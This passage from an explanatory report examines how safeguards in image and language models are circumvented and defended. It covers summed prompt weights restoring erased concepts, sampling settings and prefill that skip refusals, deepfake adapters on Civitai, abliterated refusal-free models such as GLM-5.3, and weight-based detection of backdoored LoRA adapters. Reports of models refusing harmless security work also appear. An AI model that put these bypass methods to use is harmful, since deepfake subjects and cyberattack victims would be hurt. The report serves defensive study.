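L is the error in predicting noise on pictures of the concept, and φ stands for whatever the user trains, such as an adapter. The user picks the adapter with the lowest error for a given model, and the developer picks the model that makes this lowest error as high as possible. In practice, the program alternates between simulating one step of the user's training and adjusting the model's cross-attention layers to make that step less useful.

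Zheng and Yeh erased ten objects with ESD, one at a time, and retrained each model with LoRA on 20 pictures of the erased object. Recognition of the erased objects rose from 1.3 to 45.5 percent without IMMA but reached only 2.2 percent with it. IMMA helped less with nudity. Compared with the original model, the retrained model produced about 60 percent fewer nudity detections without IMMA and 80 percent fewer with it.

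With this protection, recognition of the other nine objects fell sharply, from 70.6 to 49.3 percent, although the developer had set out to protect against only one. A user cannot detach IMMA from the weights, but these tests mostly used the same training method that IMMA had simulated. When Zheng and Yeh switched between DreamBooth and textual inversion, the protection still worked in the examples they show.

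### Teaching a model something it never knew

Concept erasure cannot remove a person or object that the model has never seen. *Erased but Recoverable* used DreamBooth to teach the original Stable Diffusion a particular dog, person and vase from four photos each. SHACE and ResAlign preserved this ability to learn new subjects. Their designers intended this because most people use the ability harmlessly.

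IMMA is the only one of these defenses that tries to block new subjects. Zheng and Yeh tested it with ten personal objects, such as a purse and a motorbike, using four to six photos of each. They measured

gap = (similarity to the real object without IMMA − similarity with IMMA) / similarity without IMMA

On one measure of similarity, the average gap was 37 percent for textual inversion, 28 percent for DreamBooth combined with LoRA, and 12 percent for DreamBooth alone. When trained using DreamBooth alone, the models learned a chair and a lighthouse slightly better with IMMA than without it. The developer also needs pictures of whatever the model should not learn. That might work for a famous cartoon character, but no developer can collect photos of every private person whose likeness someone might misuse.

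Developers can also keep a whole kind of content out of the original training. According to *HOSE* (2026), a paper on another eraser, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit and other unsafe pictures and their captions from the training data. Such a model was never trained on explicit pictures, except any the filter missed, so training it further on cartoons or pictures of a dog shouldn't bring back nudity as it does with an erased model.

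It is unclear how much the filter prevented in practice. The tests of ResAlign and SHACE include Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Suriyakumar and colleagues tested version 2.1, but all of these tests applied an eraser first, so their results cannot separate the filter's effect from the eraser's.

There is also little evidence of how much explicit content adapters later supplied. *HOSE* notes that users can often get around such safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Pan, Gao and colleagues similarly warn in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious fine-tuning can make a model produce harmful pictures even after its developer has cleaned the training data. Neither statement gives a rate for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

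Filtering the training data made O'Brien and colleagues' language models hard to retrain, but it probably protects an image model less. A model trained without nudity still learns faces, skin, poses and lighting from ordinary photos, so an adapter only has to add what is missing. Similarly, DreamBooth needs just four photos of a new dog because the model has already learned what dogs look like. The filter should therefore be much better at stopping people who only type prompts than people willing to train or download an adapter.

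## Can prompt weights and sampling settings get around safety measures?

Prompt weighting can bring back an erased concept in an image model without training anything or searching for a new vector. Language models have had comparable controls over how they pick each word, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have recently removed several of these from their newest models.

### Guidance as a sum of prompts

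Guidance exaggerates the difference between the noise a model predicts with the prompt and without it. If c is the prompt, ∅ an empty prompt and w the strength of the guidance, then

guided prediction = ε(∅) + w[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

When w is 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the program uses the model's prediction for the prompt unchanged, and above 1 it also pushes the image away from what the model would have drawn without a prompt. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) got the predictions with and without the prompt from a single network, whereas earlier guidance had needed a separate image classifier. According to *Generative Models* (2026), DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method.

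The difference in brackets is the pull of the prompt on the picture. If g(c) stands for that pull, a program can add up as many prompts as the user likes:

guided prediction = ε(∅) + w₁g(c₁) + w₂g(c₂) + …

*Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (Petsiuk and Saenko, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a car. Adding "fast" as a second prompt with a positive weight produces a sports car, while a negative weight produces a bulkier car.

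Many Stable Diffusion programs handle a negative prompt n by putting it where the empty prompt would go, as ε(n) + w[ε(c) − ε(n)]. This rearranges to

ε(∅) + w × g(c) − (w − 1) × g(n)

so a negative prompt is just another term in the sum, with a weight below zero whenever w is above 1. Weights on single words often work differently. The program scales the word's vector before the model receives it, which has a similar but less predictable effect.

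### Rebuilding a zebra from other prompts

Suppose the pull of a prompt consists of only two numbers, one for the body of a horse and one for stripes. In the original model, "zebra" gives (1, 1). A developer then erases zebras, and "zebra" gives (0, 0). The developer wants the model to keep drawing other things, so "horse" still gives (1, 0) and "stripes" still gives (0, 1). A user who enters these as two prompts with equal weights gets

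(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

which is what "zebra" gave before the erasure. A single prompt for a striped horse might not work, because its vector could lie close enough to "zebra" for the erasure to affect it too.

Weights can also make up for collateral damage. If erasing zebras had reduced "horse" to (0.5, 0), the user could give it a weight of 2.

Petsiuk and Saenko describe an erased model's pull as a mixture:

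g_erased(c) = λ(c) × replacement + (1 − λ(c)) × g_original(c)

Here λ measures how strongly the erasure affects a prompt. It is close to 1 at the erased concept and is assumed to fall off exponentially with distance, since erasers are designed to leave unrelated prompts alone. A prompt can then be far enough from the erased concept to keep most of its own original pull while still carrying part of the concept's meaning. The right sum of these prompts' pulls comes close to the original pull of the erased concept. This works only where pulls add up, as they do in the toy example. Researchers have observed this additivity for some concepts, but it is not a general law.

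They tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For nudity, they generated pictures with models edited using ESD, UCE and Selective Amnesia, running 95 prompts with five random seeds each. With ordinary prompting, the edited models produced much less nudity than the original model. With summed prompts, they produced it again, in some cases more often than the original.

The object tests covered ESD, UCE and Ablating Concepts on 13 everyday subjects and two characters, R2-D2 and Snoopy. CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text, scored each picture. The measure was the number of pictures that scored above a cutoff taken from the original model's results. If the cutoff is that model's median score, for instance, about half of its pictures pass.

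Summed prompts raised the share of passing pictures at every cutoff. Ablating Concepts was easy to circumvent after its default 100 training steps and harder to circumvent after 200. ESD and UCE suppressed the objects more strongly at first. With these two methods, the share rose manyfold, sometimes from zero, but it started so low that it could still be low after the rise. However, Petsiuk and Saenko chose their prompts by hand and did not search for the best ones, so a determined user could probably do better. The stronger erasure by ESD and UCE also seemed to make pictures of other concepts worse and less varied.

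The researchers conclude that the models still contain the information needed to draw the erased concept, but they did not compare these models with one that had never been trained on it.

Summed prompts work on any hosted service that accepts them, whereas textual inversion requires the model's weights and a search. In 2024 Petsiuk and Saenko named Midjourney and Stability AI as companies whose services accepted summed prompts. Petsiuk and Saenko also argue that training an eraser against hostile wording won't help, because that training covers inputs close to the erased concept and these prompts lie farther away. They didn't test erasers built that way, such as STEREO. A developer would also have to change the model's response to distant prompts, which would damage the ordinary uses that erasers try to protect. For high-risk settings, the two researchers advise continuing to filter the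 finished pictures.

### Subtracting unsafe content

The same arithmetic can protect users. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion produced a significant amount of inappropriate content, sometimes for prompts that hadn't asked for any. In simplified form, their method adds a term to the sum for a hand-written description of the unwanted content and gives it a negative weight.

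For example, a prompt for a painting of a battle might have a pull of (1, 0.6), where the first number stands for soldiers and the second for gore. If the safety phrase has a pull of (0, 0.6), subtracting it leaves (1, 0), which removes the gore and keeps the soldiers.

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, Safe Latent Diffusion cut recognition of objects prompted by name to less than a third of the original model's rate, and cut recognition of faces much further. That is a large effect for a method that needs no training, though most methods that edit the weights suppressed objects far more completely. The figures may not carry over to violence or nudity, because objects and faces are easier to describe in a phrase than everything a developer might consider unsafe.

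Petsiuk and Saenko left Safe Latent Diffusion out of their tests because they thought the outcome was obvious. Anyone who controls the terms of the sum can drop the safety phrase, or add it back with a positive weight, and the model then behaves as if it had no protection. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers always have that control. Customers of a hosted service have it only if the provider lets them edit the safety term or enter their own weighted prompts.

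### Sampling settings and the start of an answer

A language model has no empty prompt to push away from in ordinary use. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature. Suppose an answer to a harmful request can begin only with a refusal or with compliance. At a temperature of 1, the chance of refusal is 95 percent and the chance of compliance is 5 percent, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of refusing. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which makes them about 4.4 to 1 and raises the chance of compliance to 19 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which lowers the chance to 0.3 percent.

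The top-k and top-p settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Depending on its value, either setting can exclude or allow a rare opening to a response.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that changing only the sampling settings weakened refusals in safety-trained open-weight models. Shallow alignment makes this unsurprising, because if safety depends mostly on the first few tokens, a modest change in how the program picks them can change the whole answer. A developer who tests refusals only at the default settings will miss this weakness.

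Keeping the settings fixed doesn't remove the randomness, though. In the example, a user who keeps the default temperature and asks ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one compliant opening, if the tries are independent.

Some services also let developers directly adjust the scores a model gives to possible next words. A company can lower the score of a competitor's name so that its chatbot rarely mentions the name, or penalize words the model has already used to make its product descriptions less repetitive. The same control can make the usual wording of a refusal less likely.

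The most direct control is prefill, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. Programmers have used it to get structured data by starting the answer with an opening bracket, and novelists have used it to have a model continue a story from mid-sentence. But prefill also lets a user skip the few tokens where a refusal would normally appear. A provider that accepts prefill relies on its filters or on deeper safety training, such as that of Qi and colleagues, who trained a model to break off after a harmful opening.

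### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still allow

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the sampling settings temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have turned off reasoning, the hidden working that models do before they answer. They must also stop requesting token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so developers can't use those sampling settings on these models. Developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

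Anthropic's newest models restrict both prefill and sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests with prefill return an error, and developers should put their instructions in the system prompt instead. They should also leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, some values of which return errors. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced in October that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for high-volume work, can also reject prefill and the same sampling settings.

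Anthropic seems to have dropped support for prefill before it restricted sampling settings. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Agno, which makes software for AI agents, Claude models from version 4.6 onward don't support prefill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts changes to the sampling settings, but Anthropic rejects them on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

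On Sonnet 4.6, those settings can interfere with a different safety measure, watermarking. Anthropic marks some of its models' text with a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry this watermark if a developer had changed the temperature, top-p or top-k. A copywriter who raises the temperature to get livelier slogans could therefore lose the watermark by accident.

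Google (2026) deprecated the three settings for its Gemini models on July 21. For Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells developers to remove these settings, prefilled answers, and penalties on repeated words.

The companies have said little about why they made this change. Google Cloud says each Gemini 3 model "manages its own sampling for optimal results", which is a claim about quality. OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's October notice give no reason. OpenAI keeps the settings on models with reasoning turned off, which suggests a technical motive, because a company worried mainly about weakened refusals would have little cause to do that. Whatever the motive, the change removes some ways around a refusal.

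Removing prefill and sampling controls also takes away ordinary uses. In the forum post *About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a developer complained to Google that structured output replaces only some of what prefill did, and that nothing replaces it for continuing a text from an exact point. The developer added that safety researchers need to vary the temperature to find out when a model stops refusing. The developer was guessing in attributing the change to "legitimate safety and architectural goals", and also in claiming that every competitor still offered full control. Anthropic rejects non-default sampling settings on Claude Opus 4.8, which the post lists as an example.

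These restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, where whoever runs the model sets the temperature, edits the scores and writes the first words. One person who replied to the post had already started moving projects from Gemini to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still offers temperature and top-p.

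## What happened when people could share modified models?

People who don't want to train a model themselves can download one that someone else has modified. Civitai, founded in 2022, specializes in image models and had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind and had more than 1.2 million by early 2025. Users of both sites share adapters for art styles, cartoon characters and other harmless purposes. They have also shared tens of thousands of adapters for generating images of real people, and thousands of language models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

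### Adapters that depict real people

A deepfake is a synthetic picture or recording of an identifiable person that looks genuine. To find out how easily people could get the tools for making deepfake pictures, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 such models up to December 2024, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, or about 430 times each on average. Uploaders had tagged 80 percent of these models as LoRA adapters.

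The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to cheap fine-tuning with LoRA, and they saw a jump in uploads in August 2024, when the FLUX.1 image model came out. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photos of a person, so the person didn't have to be famous. More than 1,100 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

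The researchers then hand-labeled 15,349 models that were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux and had been downloaded fairly often. The table shows how many were for making deepfakes.

| Base model and site | Models examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
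| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

Ninety-six percent of these deepfake models depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

It is much harder to tell how many abusive pictures people made with them. Hawkins and colleagues generated none themselves, for ethical reasons, and the sites have no record of what users do with a file on their own computers. Someone who downloads an adapter may never use it, or may make thousands of pictures with it. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent "nude". These tags may understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to advertise it.

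A fairly small group supplied most of the models. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded any, and one account had uploaded 975. About half of the accounts had uploaded just one model each, so the other half, some 1,400 accounts, supplied 96 percent of the total. Civitai could have started with those accounts if it had wanted to stop the uploads. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500.

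### Paid requests

Civitai also had a feature called Bounties that let users pay others to make things for them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 public requests posted between October 15, 2023 and January 30, 2025. Of these, 2,984 (62 percent) were for a LoRA adapter and 30 percent were for finished images. Nearly half of all requests were for adult content, with an average payment of $6.

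Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 requests for deepfakes, or about 7 percent. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Most of the people requested were actors, with smaller numbers of influencers, adult performers, artists and models. In four cases the requester claimed to be the person or the person's spouse, but Civitai had no good way to check.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual. That number is probably too low, because the researchers' AI classifier used only the title and description of requests with explicit sample pictures. More importantly, a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful adapter. A requester may post ordinary portraits as samples, receive an adapter that reproduces the person's face, and then use it with any prompt.

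In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people, but users kept posting them. Civitai had a notice for such requests that limited them to non-sexual pictures for non-commercial use and included instructions for the person depicted to request removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58 percent of the sexual ones, where it mattered more.

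### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, and expected the ban to make it significantly harder to create nonconsensual AI pornography, at least for a time. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports that Civitai's payment processor also suspended its service around then.

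Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change. This is roughly consistent with the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues found earlier. If users had kept uploading 2,400 a month from January to May 2025, the total would have grown to about 46,000.

Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed the files, and users organized to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, under generic names that concealed whom the models depicted. A woman searching Hugging Face for her name would not have found the model made from her photos. Most of the models depicted female celebrities, though two depicted Vladimir Putin, which people might want to use for satire.

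Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its policy banned sexual content created without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had read the policy more strictly, because it also listed content published without the consent of the people represented. Under either reading, the company could have searched for exact copies of the deleted models by using the digital fingerprints in Wagner and Cetinic's list.

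The re-uploads that 404 Media found amounted to about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. The ban probably made the rest harder to get for anyone who had not yet downloaded them, but it did not remove the copies already on people's computers. The "Celebrity" models alone had been downloaded millions of times.

Civitai didn't remove all deepfake content from its own site. Ghosh and colleagues still found deepfake requests when they wrote their paper, and Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that both requests and responses remained available. The company has enforced at least one rule more thoroughly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to depict minors photorealistically.

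Hugging Face came under renewed criticism in 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in June that the site was hosting nudification tools aimed at a former member of Trump's cabinet and other senior US politicians. These tools turn pictures of clothed people into nudes.

### Laws on tools and pictures

An EU ban on AI nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A nudification app is a fairly clear target because it has one purpose. An adapter that reproduces someone's face is harder to classify, since it produces a sexual picture only when a user asks for one, possibly with a second adapter.

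British and American law has focused on the pictures. The UK's Online Safety Act made it an offense to share sexual deepfakes, and critics objected that people could still legally make them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offense to make such a picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let the people depicted sue.

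A victim can use most of these rules only after she finds out that a picture exists. The British offense of making a picture applies earlier, but the police would first have to learn what someone had done on a home computer. Adapters are easier to find than private pictures because uploaders publish them, which is why the policies of two websites have mattered so much.

### Language models with their refusals removed

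People share modified language models in the same way. The most popular method of removing a model's safeguards is "abliteration", which edits the model's weights to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. The US public radio station WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumbered those whose safeguards people had removed by other means.

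*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker's (2026) report for Transformer, gives a July figure of more than 6,500 models. This includes models with any of three tags that indicate missing safeguards, so it isn't directly comparable with the May figure. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an analysis of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, also describes a growing number of such models.

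These counts show that stripped models are plentiful, but the exact numbers may be unreliable because uploaders choose the tags and several entries may be compressed copies of one model for different kinds of computer. The counts also don't show how many people use the models or for what.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stripping a model of its refusals doesn't clearly count as designing it for any of these purposes. In early October 2026, the company took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that its uploader had openly marketed for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same uploader, including another stripped version of GLM-5.3, and models that other people had marketed for offensive use. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one. If it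 removed the model because of how it was advertised, uploaders can comply by rewording their advertisements without changing their models.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

The risk of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed the model after the release.

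In late September, a month after the release, researchers at Anthropic published their own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking abilities. In one test, the models had to write a complete exploit, meaning working code that takes advantage of a flaw, for known bugs in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 had a success rate of 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent. GLM-5.3's predecessor and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on those tasks.

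The researchers tested the safeguards separately, and simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. After the researchers removed the model's refusals altogether, it complied with every harmful request in another set of tests. Removing the refusals cost about $1,200, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

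A criminal group with $1,200 and the expertise can strip a model itself, so the thousands of ready-made copies on Hugging Face mainly help people who lack the money or the skill. GLM-5.3's own safeguards were also so easy to get around that a stripped copy of it adds less danger than a stripped copy of a well-protected model would.

Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight models. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that such fears are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. But the claim about the model's abilities has independent support. In an assessment published twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

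### A company that sells a model without refusals

On August 31, 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. It advertised the model for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents and red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a spokesperson said that the company's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

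Abliteration runs the model itself and sells access to it, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), so customers don't get the weights. The company could therefore check who its customers are, but SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Without them, a thief can buy much the same service as a penetration tester with a signed contract.

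Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. No federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary safety check for new models exempted open-source ones. In October, Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI". The launch came in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*).

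### Mass distribution or legitimate work?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely available stripped models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but sees giving everyone the stripped models as a different matter. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic" and worries that open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones.

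Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, regards safety training as censorship. He thinks a model without refusals simply answers questions, and that someone who has one will not necessarily misuse it. Andrew Arditi, whose research made the method possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

Security workers have the best case for fewer refusals, because their ordinary requests look like an attacker's. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers complained that it refused to answer harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. When Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, the leading US models refused to help, so it turned to GLM-5.2.

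Even occasional refusals can be a serious obstacle when a model works through a long task on its own. Suppose a red team gives an agent a job with ten steps, and the model refuses 5 percent of the time at each one, independently. The chance of finishing is

0.95¹⁰ = 60 percent

so four jobs in ten would stop partway.

This is a good argument for giving defenders a model that will do the work, but a weaker one for publishing stripped models for everyone. Hugging Face's investigators got help from an open-weight model, and nothing in the Axios account suggests they needed to strip it first. SC Media notes that some security companies value uncensored models for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune a model for their own purposes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai objects that this arrangement leaves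 out small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and these are people whom a wait for access would hurt most.

There is less evidence of actual harm than the warnings might suggest. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But five weeks is a short time, and attackers rarely announce which model they used. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that criminals or spies use freely available AI tools, but not that they needed a model whose refusals had been removed.

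### Adapters that harm the people who download them

People who download a backdoored adapter don't know what it was made to do, unlike those who downloaded the modified models described so far. The adapter misbehaves only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, so a company might install one to improve its customer service chatbot and notice nothing in months of ordinary use.

Tests of an adapter's behavior easily miss a trigger that the tester doesn't know, and testing every upload would be slow for a site with thousands of adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that examines an adapter's file without running the model.

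The product BA that a LoRA adapter adds to a weight matrix splits mathematically into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A backdoor often teaches the model one simple rule, to give a particular response whenever the trigger appears, so the researchers expected a single direction to dominate. If σ₁ is the largest singular value, its share of the total is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r)

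Suppose a harmless adapter has the singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then E is 4/10, or 0.4. If a backdoored one has 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then E is 0.9. (These numbers are invented, and the differences between real adapters are less obvious.)

The method calculates E and four other statistics, which describe the size of the change, how evenly its strength is spread, and whether a few entries are unusually large. It does this for four matrices in one layer of the model, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor, because no single statistic reliably separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in all the models.

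Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three small open-weight models, with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 harmless adapters and 100 backdoored ones. They tested each classifier on 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters not used in training. All three classified every adapter correctly.

The 100 percent accuracy in this test may not carry over to a public sharing site. The test produced no false alarms on 150 harmless adapters, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, which would mean 2,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 adapters. The researchers also made all the adapters themselves, mostly to the same specifications, and the backdoors in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set. Adapters from thousands of strangers vary far more. A backdoor with a complicated purpose, such as writing subtly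 insecure code for one particular customer, might not concentrate in a single direction. The main tests also didn't include attackers who try to avoid detection.

The experiment also can't show how many backdoored adapters are already in circulation. The method's main attraction for a site like Hugging Face is that it needs little enough computing power to run on every upload, so staff could focus on the few files that look suspicious. It would not catch an adapter that openly removes refusals or depicts a real person, because those adapters do what their users expect.

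## Which kinds of control can be offered safely?

Websites that share modified models cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A company that runs its own model can decide beforehand which controls to offer and to whom. It can put four questions to each one:

1. Is the range of possible changes small enough to check?
2. Can the provider test the result before anyone uses it?
3. Do safeguards remain that the user cannot alter?
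4. Can the provider withdraw access?

A company can test every option it offers when customers choose from a short list of presets, but may not be able to when customers can blend them. Suppose a company offers 12 preset writing styles, of which a customer picks one, and tests each style on 400 harmful requests. That takes 4,800 answers. If customers can blend the same 12 styles and set each to one of five strengths, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations, and the same test would take nearly 98 billion answers.

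A control can fail the first test and still pass the second, as fine-tuning does. Nobody can check every model that customers might fine-tune, but each model stays fixed once training ends, so the provider can test it then. The provider can't do this for a steering vector that the customer changes with every request. The other two tests matter when the checks have missed something.

The table assumes that the provider runs the model, except in the last row.

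| Control | Small range? | Testable before use? | Safeguards remain? | Can be withdrawn? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset styles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Offer widely, because the provider can test every option |
| Free prompts | No | No | Yes | Yes | Offer behind filters, because prompts leave the safety training in place but can get around it |
| Prompt weights | No | No | Yes, if users cannot edit the safety phrase | Yes | Filter the finished pictures, because sums of harmless prompts can restore an erased concept |
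| Sampling settings | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Offer within tested limits, because there are only a few numbers to vary |
| Learned input vectors | No | Yes, if the provider stores the vector | Mainly filters on the output | Yes | Test each vector and filter the pictures, because a text filter cannot read a vector |
| Chosen steering features | Only for a short list | Single features, but not every combination | Yes | Yes | Offer a short tested list, because harmless-looking features can weaken refusals |
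| Arbitrary steering vectors | No | Only if the customer must submit them first | Yes, but some may work less well | Yes | Limit to vetted researchers, because almost any direction can weaken refusals |
| Hosted fine-tuning | No | Partly | Yes, but some may work less well | Yes | Limit to vetted customers and audit the jobs, because even harmless data can undo safety training |
| Downloadable weights | No | Only the original model | No | No | Release only if the model would be acceptable without refusals, because users can remove them |

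A provider that offers five temperatures, four values of top-p and three of top-k has 60 combinations to test. Because sampling is random, it might try each of 400 requests ten times per combination, for 240,000 answers in total, which is a lot but feasible. Prefill and changes to the scores of single words don't belong in the same row as these settings, since they can skip or suppress the opening of a refusal and have far too many possible values to test. Hosted fine-tuning only partly passes the second test, because a model can have a hidden trigger and the best auditing agent described earlier caught little more than half of the harmful jobs.

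Providers can withdraw access quickly, but they may have to cut off more users than intended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. More often, providers close individual accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. A ban prevents further use through that account, but the user keeps any answers already received.

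Free-form prompts fail the first two tests, but nearly every provider offers them because a chatbot would be of little use without them. Their safety therefore depends heavily on safeguards outside the model.

### How input and output classifiers work

The usual external safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores text for signs of harm. An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The provider sets a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

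Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trained such classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. The system refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a more accurate successor that uses less computation.

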